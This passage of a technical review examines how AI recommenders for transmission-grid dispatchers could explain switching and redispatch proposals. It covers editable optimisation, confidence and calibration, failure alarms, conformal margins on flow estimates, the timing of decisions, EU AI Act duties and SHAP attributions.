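A menu contains only the options the software put on it. Gardner and colleagues let the dispatcher change the menu and run the optimisation again, because an optimiser can't easily represent much of what dispatchers care about. They list 14 constraints on switching actions, and only four go directly into the mathematical model: current and voltage limits, the same limits in neighbouring grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned equipment outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, wear on the switches, the order of switching, whether staff are available, and the effort of checking an unfamiliar layout.

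In their prototype, the dispatcher reviews the proposed switching and can confirm, edit, add or forbid actions. For each hour, the dispatcher then fixes the layout, allows a few candidate layouts, or leaves the choice open, and the software optimises again. It reuses earlier calculations for everything that has not changed, so repeated rounds stay quick.

Gardner and colleagues optimised switching on a 120-bus test grid modelled on Germany's expected 2037 grid, over 12 hours of a December day. Their first optimisation improved the objective, mainly redispatch cost plus a penalty for curtailing renewables, by 47.3% compared with no switching. But it needed 76 switching actions, and from the sixth hour it alternated between the same two layouts. They doubted that any transmission system operator would accept it.

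They suspected that the two layouts were nearly equivalent. To check, they fixed each in turn for the later hours, and the objective worsened by at most 0.5%. They kept the better one, extended it to the fifth hour, and changed one substation in the layout for the first three hours so that it matched the rest. The final plan had 10 switching actions, 86.8% fewer than the original plan, and its objective was 0.2% worse. It was outside the set of layouts the software had searched, so no ranking of the original candidates would have included it.

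The result illustrates how little may separate a recommended plan from one that a dispatcher would much rather carry out. But Gardner and colleagues describe the procedure as an exemplary operator-guided process and report no dispatchers taking part, so the judgement that fewer switching actions were worth 0.2% appears to be their own.

Their loop can also answer "why not?" without any insight into the model. The dispatcher rules out the recommended action, the software finds the best plan without it, and the difference between the two plans is the answer. In the worked grid, a dispatcher would forbid opening the tie and allow only redispatch. The software would find a plan with 20 MW of redispatch at B, which shows that keeping the tie closed costs €2,000 an hour. The dispatcher can then decide whether B's back-up is worth that much this evening. However, the comparison covers only what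 the objective includes. If the real objection to a layout were short-circuit currents, and the objective left them out, the software would put a price on the layout without indicating that it was unsafe.

### What pulp-mill operators preferred

Studies of control rooms outside the grid have compared explanations more directly. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp mills, for an hour each, during shifts. The operators try to keep the Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, close to a target of about 30. When it drifts, they plot up to the past eight hours of related measurements. If that doesn't show the cause, they look for a similar situation weeks, months or a year earlier and see what worked then.

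Zhang and colleagues built a display around this habit. A model forecasts the Kappa value, and if the forecast falls outside the desired range of 27 to 32, the display shows five similar past situations in which the value stayed in range. Beside them, bars show how much weight the model gave each sensor. The researchers call the past situations counterfactuals, but acknowledge that they don't identify the smallest change that would correct the forecast.

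Five operators from one company tried the prototype. Four said the two explanations together best helped them understand why the model made its predictions. Three said the past situations alone helped them find out which adjustment to make, and one chose both explanations. Nearly all made heavy use of the panel for comparing past and present, but some were dissatisfied when the past case didn't match current readings exactly. They wanted to know when it had happened and what else had been going on. The researchers also discovered too late that some sensors in the prototype were misnamed, so they told the operators to treat it as a mock-up.

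The finding most likely to apply to grid dispatchers is that people preferred one kind of explanation for understanding a forecast and another for choosing an adjustment. The bars seem to have helped them understand the model, and the past cases seem to have helped them decide what to do. This fits the distinction between an input counterfactual and an alternative action, but with only five people the evidence is weak.

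The past cases themselves transfer less well. A mill operator can adjust many of the variables that distinguish a good past situation from the present one, but a dispatcher can't adjust the load at C. Two evenings with the same loads may also be quite different if a circuit was out for maintenance on one of them. Past records also don't include the effects of contingencies that didn't happen. A past evening with 160 MW at B, 480 MW at C and the tie closed would appear trouble-free, with the A–B circuits at 67%, because neither circuit tripped. A dispatcher relying on it would conclude that the tie can stay closed. A past case would be a safe comparison only if the display also showed the post-contingency flows for that evening.

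### Do dispatchers ask for alternatives?

The overview table in GridOptions is the closest thing to a request from dispatchers, because its users asked for it during development. The developers don't say how many people asked or quote them, but the feature is specific and went into daily use. Their account is stronger support than the design papers offer. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes dispatchers who fix a substation, ask for new options and compare again, but these are scenarios that the researchers wrote. The scenarios were informed by two think-aloud sessions in the control room, which showed that how much dispatchers can explore depends on the time available.

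In the recorded sessions, the three dispatchers used the table to choose an option and don't seem to have studied the ones they rejected. A menu of three options, or a single recommendation with the default strategy beside it, might have served them as well as a menu of 25. Viebahn and colleagues did not compare the menu with a single recommendation.

Some evidence also suggests that the alternative dispatchers care about most is the normal layout. TenneT's dispatchers prefer to keep every coupler closed whenever feasible. The constraints that Westerbeck and colleagues drew from experts' refusals include minimising the number of switching actions, keeping voltage angles and magnitudes safe, and coordinating with neighbouring grids. But the interviewers asked for objections to a proposal, not for a better one, so it is unclear whether the experts would have wanted a different topology or no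 change to the grid.

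## How sure is the system, and sure of what?

The comparison between opening the tie and redispatching assumed that C's load would be 480 MW. That figure is a forecast, and some remedies tolerate larger forecast errors than others. Suppose the errors at C follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 MW, so that the load is between 440 and 520 MW on about two evenings in three. Suppose also, to simplify the arithmetic, that B's load is exactly 160 MW.

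### The odds on each remedy

With the tie closed and one A–B circuit lost, the other circuit exceeds its limit once C's load passes 420 MW. That is 60 MW below the forecast, or 1.5 standard deviations. The probability of an overload is therefore

$$P(P_C > 420) = \Phi\left(\frac{480 - 420}{40}\right) = \Phi(1.5) = 0.93$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The same calculation works for each remedy, with a different threshold.

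| Option | Load at C above which some single loss causes an overload | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 420 MW | 93% |
| 20 MW more at B | 480 MW | 50% |
| Open the tie | 500 MW | 31% |
| 40 MW more at B | 540 MW | 7% |

Redispatching 20 MW removes the overload exactly at the forecast load, but forecast error leaves about a 50% chance of an overload. Redispatching 40 MW reduces that risk to 7% and doubles the cost to €4,000 an hour. Opening the tie is riskier than redispatching 40 MW because a surviving A–C circuit would then carry all of the error in C's forecast, whereas with the tie closed only a fifth of that error reaches the surviving A–B circuit.

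All four probabilities assume that a circuit trips. If the chance of that in the next hour is one in ten thousand, the chance of an actual overload is even smaller, even if the dispatcher does nothing. A dispatcher who sees "93%" needs to know that this is the chance of breaching N-1, and that an actual overload tonight is unlikely.

Suppose the recommender instead displays "Open the tie, confidence 0.9". Several different probabilities could be behind that number:

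- The grid needs a remedy with a probability of 93%.
- Opening the tie leaves the grid N-1 secure with a probability of 69%.
- Opening the tie turns an insecure grid into a secure one with a probability of 62%, because on 7% of evenings the grid would have been secure anyway.
- Opening the tie removes the overload on A–B with a probability of 100%, whatever C's load turns out to be.

A neural network that ranks actions often gives each one a score and scales the scores to add up to one. A score of 0.9 then means that training favoured this action strongly over the others on the list, but the score could be just as high if every action were poor.

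### Four sources of doubt

A confidence indicator can describe uncertainty about the forecast, the calculated flows, the recommended action, or how closely the situation resembles the recommender's training data. A dispatcher would respond differently to each.

| What is in doubt | In the worked grid | What a dispatcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | C's load may not be 480 MW | Wait for a newer forecast, or choose a remedy with more margin |
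| The flow estimate | A learned model's figure of 192 MW may be wrong | Run a power-flow study |
| The action | Opening the tie leaves a 31% chance of an N-1 violation | Compare it with other remedies |
| Familiarity | The training data may contain no evening with an A–C circuit out for maintenance | Set the recommendation aside, or check it from scratch |

Doubt about the action comes partly from the other kinds of doubt. Forecast error alone gives the flow on the surviving A–B circuit a standard deviation of 8 MW, a fifth of C's 40 MW. If a learned model estimated that flow with an independent error that had a standard deviation of 6 MW, the combined standard deviation would be $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$ MW. The risk that remains after 40 MW of redispatch at B would then rise from 7% to 12%. A power-flow study would remove the extra risk in seconds, but no study can remove the risk from the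 forecast. A display that merged the two would hide the part the dispatcher can remove.

A recommender's unfamiliarity with a situation is harder to express in megawatts. If its training covered only evenings when power flows over the tie from B to C, it might still give opening the tie a score of 0.9 on a day when B has the larger load. Opening the tie would then make the outage worse, but the score may not reflect that because it is based on training that included no such days.

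### Calibration

A probability is calibrated if the event happens as often as the probability implies. If a tool puts the risk of an overload at 30% on many evenings, an overload should occur on about 30% of them. This is hard to check for N-1 because the outage rarely happens. But a developer can take the loads recorded on a given evening, remove the circuit in a power-flow study, and see whether an overload would have followed.

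Suppose a developer did this for 100 evenings that all had the forecast in the worked grid, and found the following.

| Overload after an outage | Probability the tool gave | Evenings in 100 when the recorded loads would have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, nothing done | 93% | 84 |
| A–C, tie open | 31% | 37 |
| A–B, 40 MW more at B | 7% | 16 |

The tool is overconfident. These frequencies are what we would expect if the standard deviation of the forecast errors were actually 60 MW. In the middle row, the difference between 37 evenings and 31 could be chance, but the differences in the other two rows are too large for that. The error matters most in the last row, where a dispatcher who paid to limit the risk to 7% faced more than twice that.

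With real data the forecasts would differ from evening to evening, so the developer would group them by stated probability, such as 0 to 10% or 10 to 20%, and compare each group's average forecast with the observed frequency. For rare events, this comparison needs many evenings of data to be meaningful. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. A tool that gave the long-run average risk every evening would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide on which evenings to act.

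### An alarm instead of a number

A recommender can also convey doubt by warning the dispatcher only when it is likely to fail. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) describe a competition they ran in 2021 that rewarded such warnings. It attracted 100 participants. The entrants' software agents had to operate a simulated grid, one third of the standard 118-bus network, through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An "opponent" program disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent failed a week if any customers lost their supply.

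Marot and colleagues, several of whom work at RTE, expect dispatchers to remain in charge for the foreseeable future. They argue that a dispatcher can come to trust an imperfect agent by knowing when to take over from it. Without a warning, the dispatcher would have to supervise the agent constantly, which they think may be physiologically impossible. If the agent almost never fails, dispatchers stop following the grid closely and, when they have to step in, don't know what has gone wrong or where. The researchers model the warning on automated cars that ask the driver to take over.

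An alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid. To be of use, it had to come early enough for a dispatcher to study the problem, but not so early that it could refer to anything. The organisers set the ideal at 35 minutes before the failure and ignored alarms less than 10 or more than 60 minutes ahead. The scores they report for individual weeks fit this formula, where $a$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure:

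$$S = 100 \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{a - 35}{25}\right)^2\right) \times F$$

$F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about two-thirds if it didn't. An alarm that came 20 minutes ahead but named the wrong area therefore earned 43 points. An agent that failed without a valid alarm lost 200 points, and one that got through the week received 100 points regardless of its alarms. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up 70%.

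To stop agents from raising alarms all the time, the organisers gave the imagined dispatcher an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one unit left could not raise an alarm.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. These alarms were reasonably well timed, coming 15 to 45 minutes ahead. Judging from the scores, however, only one of the nine named the right area, fewer than expected from guessing among three areas. Most of the missed failures came within minutes of the opponent's attack on an important line, too soon for a useful warning.

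The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms for eight failures over the days it kept the grid running. The scoring rule allowed this because an unnecessary alarm used up only some of the budget. In a control room, each alarm would have interrupted someone. An alarm is also not a probability, so nobody could check its calibration without knowing what level of risk was supposed to trigger it. The runner-up came closest to having such a level, because part of its alarm system was a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, as a percentage, and allowed one above 70%.

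The winner used a simpler test that a dispatcher could easily understand. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. Telling a dispatcher that the search found no remedy within four actions is more useful than giving a score, although the message's reliability depends on how good the search was.

Marot and colleagues also tested alarm rules on two agents, one that never acted and one that used simulations to choose its actions. Their first rule raised an alarm if one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the agent that never acted and in 10 for the more capable one. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, raised the totals to 21 and 13. A capable agent's failures are harder to foresee because it has already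 dealt with the obvious problems, so dispatchers may get less reliable warnings from a better recommender.

The organisers concluded that neither winning agent was trustworthy enough yet. No dispatcher took part, so the 35-minute ideal and the attention budget are the organisers' assumptions about what a dispatcher could use.

### Predicting when an agent will fail

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, trained a separate model to predict when an agent would fail. They ran three agents, one of which did nothing, ten times each through 1,662 week-long scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, and collected about 40,000 failures. Their best model used the state of the grid to predict whether the agent would survive or would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. It chose correctly among these four outcomes in 82% of cases. It distinguished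 survival from failure correctly 87% of the time, and it did equally well on a separate set of scenarios.

The model's warning was weakest at the earliest point, 25 minutes before a failure, when it still gave survival an average probability of 38%. A dispatcher who needs half an hour to study a problem would want a better warning that early. Lehna and colleagues note that a sudden line loss can cause a grid that looked healthy 25 minutes earlier to fail, and no model could have predicted that from the data.

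They also found that the model gave survival an average probability of 90% in states where the agent did survive. A dispatcher can't tell from that average whether the model is calibrated, meaning whether the agent survives about 90% of the time when the model shows 90%. That rate depends on how common failures are, and half of the test cases were failures by design. Suppose only one in a hundred tense moments in a real control room led to failure, and the model were wrong 13% of the time in either direction. In 1,000 such moments it would catch about nine of the ten failures and raise about 129 false alarms, so a warning would be right about 6% of the time.

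The simulated grid also made the task easier because about a tenth of the failures came from attacks on a single line that no available action could remedy. A model can learn to recognise these attacks without learning much about how agents go wrong.

AI4REALNET, which part-funded this work, has since tried to separate the reasons for doubt. Bessa groups the failure predictor with uncertainty modelling under the heading "alarm functions". The project's report for October 2024 to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NetwOrk operation* (published on CORDIS, the EU's research information service), describes better failure prediction using neural networks that follow the structure of the grid. It also describes work on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more training data, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent variation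 such as tomorrow's gusts of wind. The report gives no figures for how well any of this works.

*RL agent failure forecast*, a software package that appears to come from the same project, combines two measures of uncertainty to estimate the probability that the agent will fail after a line disconnects. One model estimates the error to expect in the load and generation forecasts. Another, an evidential neural network, estimates how well the training data support its own prediction, so predictions for unfamiliar grid states should show little support. Two language models then turn the results into rules people can read. The package runs on the grid from the 2021 competition.

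The doubts in the table need separate measures, because a combined measure hides the source of the doubt. A 40% chance of failure because tomorrow's wind is uncertain and a 40% chance because the recommender was not trained on a grid like this one call for different responses. A readable rule could preserve the difference if it named the measure that triggered it. The distinction will matter to dispatchers soon, because the project plans to move its assistant from simulation towards real operation. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that this move includes alerting the operator when limited data prevent the assistant from working fully autonomously.

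### Margins on a learned flow estimate

Doubt about flow estimates has received more rigorous treatment. In *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems* (Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis, 2026), the starting point is GridFM, a neural network that estimates voltages and line loadings after an outage much faster than a full AC power flow. The method for attaching a margin to each estimate, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the errors:

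1. Run the network on a set of cases that it did not train on and for which a solver has supplied the true answers.
2. Record how far the estimate fell short of the true loading in each case, and sort these errors.
3. For 90% coverage with 99 cases, take the 90th smallest error as the margin.
4. Add the margin to every new estimate, and flag the line if the total exceeds its limit.

If the margin for the surviving A–B circuit were 8 percentage points, a loading estimate of 95% would have an upper bound of 103%, and the line would appear as a possible overload. The true loading should stay below the bound in at least 90% of new cases, if they resemble the cases used to set the margin. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis calculate a separate margin for each line and each number of simultaneous outages, from one to five.

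On the 118-bus grid, the best version of the network found 74% of the overloads without the margin and 93% with it, while the DC approximation found 80%. But the margin also led to more false alarms, lowering the share of flagged cases that were real overloads from 54% to 33%. For the DC approximation, that share was 10%. For single outages, the ones that N-1 concerns, 21% of the cases the network flagged with the margin were real overloads.

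A 90% margin doesn't guarantee finding 90% of overloads, though a dispatcher reading "90% confidence" would reasonably expect it to. On a smaller, 24-bus grid, a version trained only on single outages found just 52% of overloads despite the same target. It found 94% for single outages but 43% for five at once. The likely reason is that the guarantee covers all cases together, and most cases are not overloads. If the errors are largest on the few heavily loaded lines, the method can meet its target and still miss half of the overloads.

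Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis regard a false alarm as a minor problem because it only triggers a verification run. That is true if software does the verifying, but if the flagged lines went straight to the dispatcher's screen, four out of five N-1 warnings would waste the dispatcher's time. Such margins therefore seem better suited to choosing which cases a solver should check than to being displayed. They matter less for recommenders such as GridOptions, which run every strategy through the operational simulator anyway, so the main uncertainty is in the forecast.

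Work on the forecast itself is more advanced at lower voltages. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) forecasts overload alarms for transformers in local networks. It estimates both kinds of uncertainty in the load, calculates how significant each predicted overload is, and tests whether the alarm would hold up if the forecast were wrong. A dispatcher facing the 31% risk at C could use the same three pieces of information, but on a transmission grid would also need to know which contingency causes the overload.

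### Do dispatchers want to see it?

According to the public page for Bessa's AINETUS platform, operators need to understand "why and how confident that recommendation is". This is the developers' view, though a plausible one. The competition, the failure predictors and the conformal margins rest on a similar view, but none of that work includes a test with dispatchers. It is still unclear whether dispatchers would interpret a probability correctly or act differently because of it.

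Dispatchers have commented on confidence only indirectly, as in the complaints about wrong answers that Svensson collected. The engineer who tried ACAT felt he had used it too little to judge its reliability. A record of past performance would help him judge it better than a score on each recommendation would. He could weigh a statement such as "On 100 evenings like this, opening the tie would have left the grid insecure 37 times" without knowing anything about the model.

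Their behaviour offers a stronger hint. When TenneT's dispatchers leave an N-1 overload alone because they expect the weather or the price to clear it, they are already judging a probability. In the worked grid, they would be relying on a 7% chance that C's load will fall below 420 MW. Showing that figure might stop a dispatcher from waiting in vain. It would have helped less during the event Koster watched. A standard deviation based on ordinary forecast errors doesn't allow for a producer's false declaration, so the tool would have given a wrong answer with high confidence.

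## How do the needs change with the time available and with the person asking?

A dispatcher planning for tomorrow evening has time to weigh a probability and compare options, but may have only minutes to act after a circuit trips. Other people also need explanations, some long after the event.

### Two sessions in TenneT's control room

The main evidence about time comes from two sessions in which senior and regional dispatchers at TenneT thought aloud as they worked. Koster and colleagues concluded that dispatchers' decisions depend strongly on the time left and how predictable the situation is. As real time approaches, the forecast becomes more certain, but the dispatcher has less time to use it.

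Koster and colleagues don't give the number of participants or quote any of them. Their sessions may be the two half-shifts that Koster observed for the thesis, in which case the two texts are not independent evidence. Koster adds in the thesis that dispatchers concentrated on the immediate problem during congestion, and occasionally watched only the bar charts of line loading on the central display. They returned to forecasts, prices and maintenance schedules once the pressure eased. Koster considers information about longer-term matters counterproductive during congestion.

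The worked grid shows how falling uncertainty affects a recommendation. Suppose the forecast for C stays at 480 MW from the day before until the evening, and only its error shrinks. The standard deviations here are invented.

| Time of forecast | Standard deviation | Chance that the grid needs a remedy | Chance that opening the tie leaves it N-1 secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 80 MW | 77% | 60% |
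| That afternoon | 40 MW | 93% | 69% |
| An hour ahead | 10 MW | Almost 100% | 98% |

A day ahead, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the grid will need no corrective action. An hour ahead, there is little doubt about the forecast, so a confidence figure gives the dispatcher almost no new information.

Koster and colleagues then proposed three patterns of work, one each for real time, later the same day (intraday) and the day before. Koster developed them with control-room experts, and data scientists and lead engineers on the GridOptions project checked that they were realistic. No dispatcher tried them, partly because staff shortages made that impractical.

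### Real time: a circuit has tripped

In the real-time pattern, the software reports an outage, a severe violation and the urgency of acting. The dispatcher looks at the remedies that earlier N-1 calculations produced and asks which would work on the latest data and still work after a further loss. This is called an N-2 check because it covers two losses in all. The dispatcher asks for an answer in under five minutes and limits the search to the affected region. The software shows the results with their trade-offs, and the dispatcher picks one plan.

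Suppose one of the two A–B circuits in the example grid has tripped with the tie closed, and the other now carries 192 MW. The dispatcher could open the tie, or keep it closed and order 20 MW more from the plant at B.

| Remedy | Surviving A–B circuit now | If that circuit also trips | If an A–C circuit trips instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the tie | 160 MW (89%) | B has no supply | 480 MW (96%) on the other A–C circuit |
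| 20 MW more at B | 180 MW (100%) | B's supply comes over the tie, at 140 MW (70%) | 253 MW (141%) on the A–B circuit |

Neither remedy works after every further loss, so a display could correctly mark both as "not N-2 secure", but that wouldn't help the dispatcher choose between them. The dispatcher needs to know which loss would make each one fail. A thunderstorm over the A–C route, for example, would be a reason to open the tie.

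This design starts with a known outage and ends with a single plan, but the dispatcher Koster watched faced an unexplained overload and combined a temporary fix with redispatch. He could wait to learn the cause until the fix was in place, but he still needed it to close the case.

### Intraday: a plan in steps

In the intraday pattern, a forecast shows congestion later in the day, and the dispatcher wants a plan they can add to if the forecast gets worse. The dispatcher reviews the available strategies and sees that most of the effective ones use the same layout at one substation. The dispatcher keeps that layout and asks the software for the best layout at a second substation, then keeps both and asks for a further step to deal with the remaining congestion. The software shows the results for two scenarios. The dispatcher adopts all the steps, has the software repeat the studies with each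 new forecast, and asks for an alert if conditions exceed what the plan can handle.

A plan of this kind for the worked grid would have three steps:

1. Keep the tie closed while C's load is below 420 MW.
2. Open the tie between 420 and 500 MW.
3. Above 500 MW, also order one extra megawatt from the plant at C for every megawatt of load over 500.

At 520 MW, the extra generation would cost €800 an hour. With the tie closed, removing the overload at that load would take about 33 MW from the plant at B and cost about €3,300 an hour. The most useful explanation of this plan is the two limits, 420 and 500 MW, because they show when to move to the next step.

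Koster's observations support part of this design. TenneT's forecasts ran only every one to three hours, which dispatchers said limited their usefulness in real time. The forecasts also gave no reason for a predicted problem, so dispatchers looked for one in the weather, the maintenance schedule and changes in demand. If an alert showed that C's forecast had risen to 510 MW, a dispatcher would probably want to know why, because a heatwave and a data error would call for different responses.

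### Day-ahead: several possible evenings

In the day-ahead pattern, the software shows four forecasts that all contain congestion but differ in its severity and location. The dispatcher wants to know what the forecasts have in common and whether one plan would cover them. The dispatcher picks two that diverge, requests a study of each, and then has the software test each forecast's remedies against the other. Even after finding a robust plan, the dispatcher waits and monitors how it holds up.

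Testing a remedy against several forecasts can reveal differences that line loadings don't show. Suppose one forecast for the worked grid has 160 MW at B and 480 MW at C, and another has 280 MW at B and 120 MW at C. Both put 120 MW on each A–B circuit and 192 MW on the survivor if one trips, so the A–B display looks the same. But opening the tie lowers the 192 MW to 160 MW under the first forecast and raises it to 280 MW under the second, because the tie carries power from B to C in the first and from C to B in the second. Ordering 20 MW more generation at B lowers the flow on the surviving circuit to 180 MW under both.

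Koster also drew an interface with a timeline, on which a dispatcher could keep several plans and watch their effects change as forecasts arrive. Two TenneT experts, the lead engineer and a control-room researcher, reviewed it in separate one-hour sessions. Both liked the timeline, which the engineer compared to a rain radar. But the engineer doubted that dispatchers should need to steer the optimisation so much, and thought the optimisation should ideally do a perfect job without help once it was properly constrained. The researcher said the panel for managing reports drew attention to "a system feature that is not directly relevant to decision-making". Developers therefore disagree about how much dispatchers should take part, and these comments are not evidence of what dispatchers would prefer.

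### What must be visible at once

Nobody has tested which explanations dispatchers need first at each stage. The table is an inference from the two sessions, the three designs and the calculations above.

| Explanation | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | At once: what has failed, and which further loss would defeat the remedy | At once | At once, for each forecast |
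| Physical reasoning | On request | On request | At once, where a remedy works in one forecast and fails in another |
| Alternatives | Two or three, with the time each takes | A plan in steps | A full menu, tested against several forecasts |
| Confidence | Only a warning, for instance that measurements conflict | The limits at which each step stops working | The spread between forecasts |
| Flows | At once, now and after the next loss | At once, for each step | A summary, with details on request |

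The full list of options and the spread between forecasts matter only in planning. In real time, the reasoning can wait because the flows already show whether the remedy works. But a dispatcher under pressure may never ask for it, and so may not notice that tonight's grid resembles the evening when opening the tie does harm. The safest real-time recommendation is therefore one that the dispatcher studied earlier. Koster and colleagues' design allows for this by starting from existing plans, much as GridOptions did with its fixed shortlist.

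### Senior and regional dispatchers

At TenneT, regional dispatchers each look after one part of the grid and spend most of the shift on monitoring, switching and maintenance. They handle simple congestion, often under supervision, and follow set procedures. Senior dispatchers oversee the whole grid, take over difficult congestion and decide on redispatch. Koster's comparison of the roles draws on conversations with two people in each.

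The senior dispatcher needs the comparison between remedies to decide whether B's back-up is worth €2,000 an hour. The colleague who carries out the switching needs to know which switches to operate, in what order, and whether anyone is working near them. Koster notes that even routine switching requires coordination with people on site, because it is loud and could endanger maintenance staff.

The regional dispatcher also needs part of the reason. If the tie is open until 21:00, nobody should take an A–B circuit out for maintenance before then, because B would depend on the one remaining circuit. A bare instruction to open the tie doesn't convey this. Senior dispatchers also need information from their regional colleagues, who tell them about local developments that a recommender may not have in its data.

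There is little evidence about how regional dispatchers would use an explanation. All eight users in the GridOptions evaluation were senior dispatchers, and the designed patterns describe a single "operator" without distinguishing the roles. A less experienced regional dispatcher might want more of the physical reasoning, or prefer a reference to the relevant procedure.

### People who ask afterwards

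The next shift takes over decisions it didn't make. Koster saw TenneT's dispatchers treat each problem as an open case and follow it until it was resolved, sometimes using a notepad. A dispatcher who arrives to find the tie open needs to know why, what protection B has lost, and when the tie can close again. Koster suggests that the software could log plans and decisions and produce an update for the incoming shift, but TenneT's dispatchers have not tried this.

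An engineer investigating a bad recommendation needs its inputs more than its conclusions. In the TenneT event, the useful facts would have been the facility's declared and measured output, with the time of each reading. To tell whether the forecast or the search was at fault, the engineer would also need the software version and the options it rejected.

Auditors and regulators may ask for an explanation months after a decision. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, Tirupati and Fu (2025) write that ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid and electricity market, requires its software to be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. The reasons they give are keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications, data retention and risk management. Most of these concern people who review a decision afterward. The list covers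 grid and market software in general, and Tirupati and Fu don't match reasons to requirements or attribute any of them to dispatchers. The machine-learning tools ERCOT was using at the time detected cyber threats and forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and none proposed remedial actions.

If the reproducibility requirement means that the same inputs must give the same output, a company using a tool like GridOptions, which draws its weights at random, would have to save the draw as well as the forecast, or at least the list of strategies the dispatcher saw. Traceable presumably means that a reviewer can follow a recommendation back to its data. A dispatcher has little use for either property during an outage.

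Tirupati and Fu also adopt four principles from NIST, the US standards institute. A system should explain its decisions, suit the explanation to the audience, describe accurately how it reached the decision, and recognise when it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable result. Accuracy and suitability can conflict in a control room. An accurate account of how GridOptions chose a strategy would include hundreds of penalties along a route through the day, which might suit an auditor but not a dispatcher with five minutes. The software could store the whole account and display only what each reader needs. The record should also cover refusals, which Europe's regional security coordinators already have to report.

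### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets explanation duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions stating its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for over-reliance, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. Article 12 requires automatic logs. A provider could meet much of this with good documentation and training. None of the three articles requires a recommender to name the contingency or show post-contingency flows.

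These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

It is uncertain whether they will ever apply to a recommender. In electricity supply, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, part of its help desk for the Act, gives as an in-scope example a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution or grid stability. A system that warns the control centre of an impending outage is out of scope, because it "only enriches the decision-making options" and a false warning causes no outage. Demand forecasting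 is also out of scope.

A switching recommender falls between these examples. Like the warning system, it adds to the dispatcher's options and doesn't act by itself. But following a wrong recommendation to open the tie could black out B, so the Commission's argument about false warnings doesn't apply. The examples also come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

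The 2026 amendment makes the provider's stated purpose more important. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance or performance optimisation don't qualify. A TSO that builds its own recommender would therefore write the description that helps decide its duties. Describing the recommender as preventing N-1 violations would make a high-risk classification more likely than describing it as reducing redispatch costs. The description may not settle the classification, because the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A recommender that finds its proposals by conventional optimisation may not count as an AI system under the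 Act.

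## What do general-purpose explanation methods supply, and what do they leave out?

A provider that has to make a recommender's output interpretable can start with existing explanation methods that work on almost any model. The best known is SHAP. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) lists uses of it on models of grid stability, line risk and the control of solar plants. Most of that work explains a model's estimate of some quantity, but a dispatcher who receives a proposal to open the tie wants an explanation of the action.

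### How the methods work

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's output. SHAP takes its rule for dividing the output from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who earn something together should split it. Here the players are the inputs. The calculation starts with every input at a reference value, such as its average. It then switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input $i$ is

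$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest keep their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

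Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the difference from the reference, inputs with the same effect get the same share, an input that never changes the output gets nothing, and combining two models in fixed proportions combines their shares in the same proportions. In their example, three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100. Each party gets a third of the credit for passing a vote, because any two of them have a majority.

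The number of groups doubles with every extra input, so for a model with a hundred loads the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of the groups.

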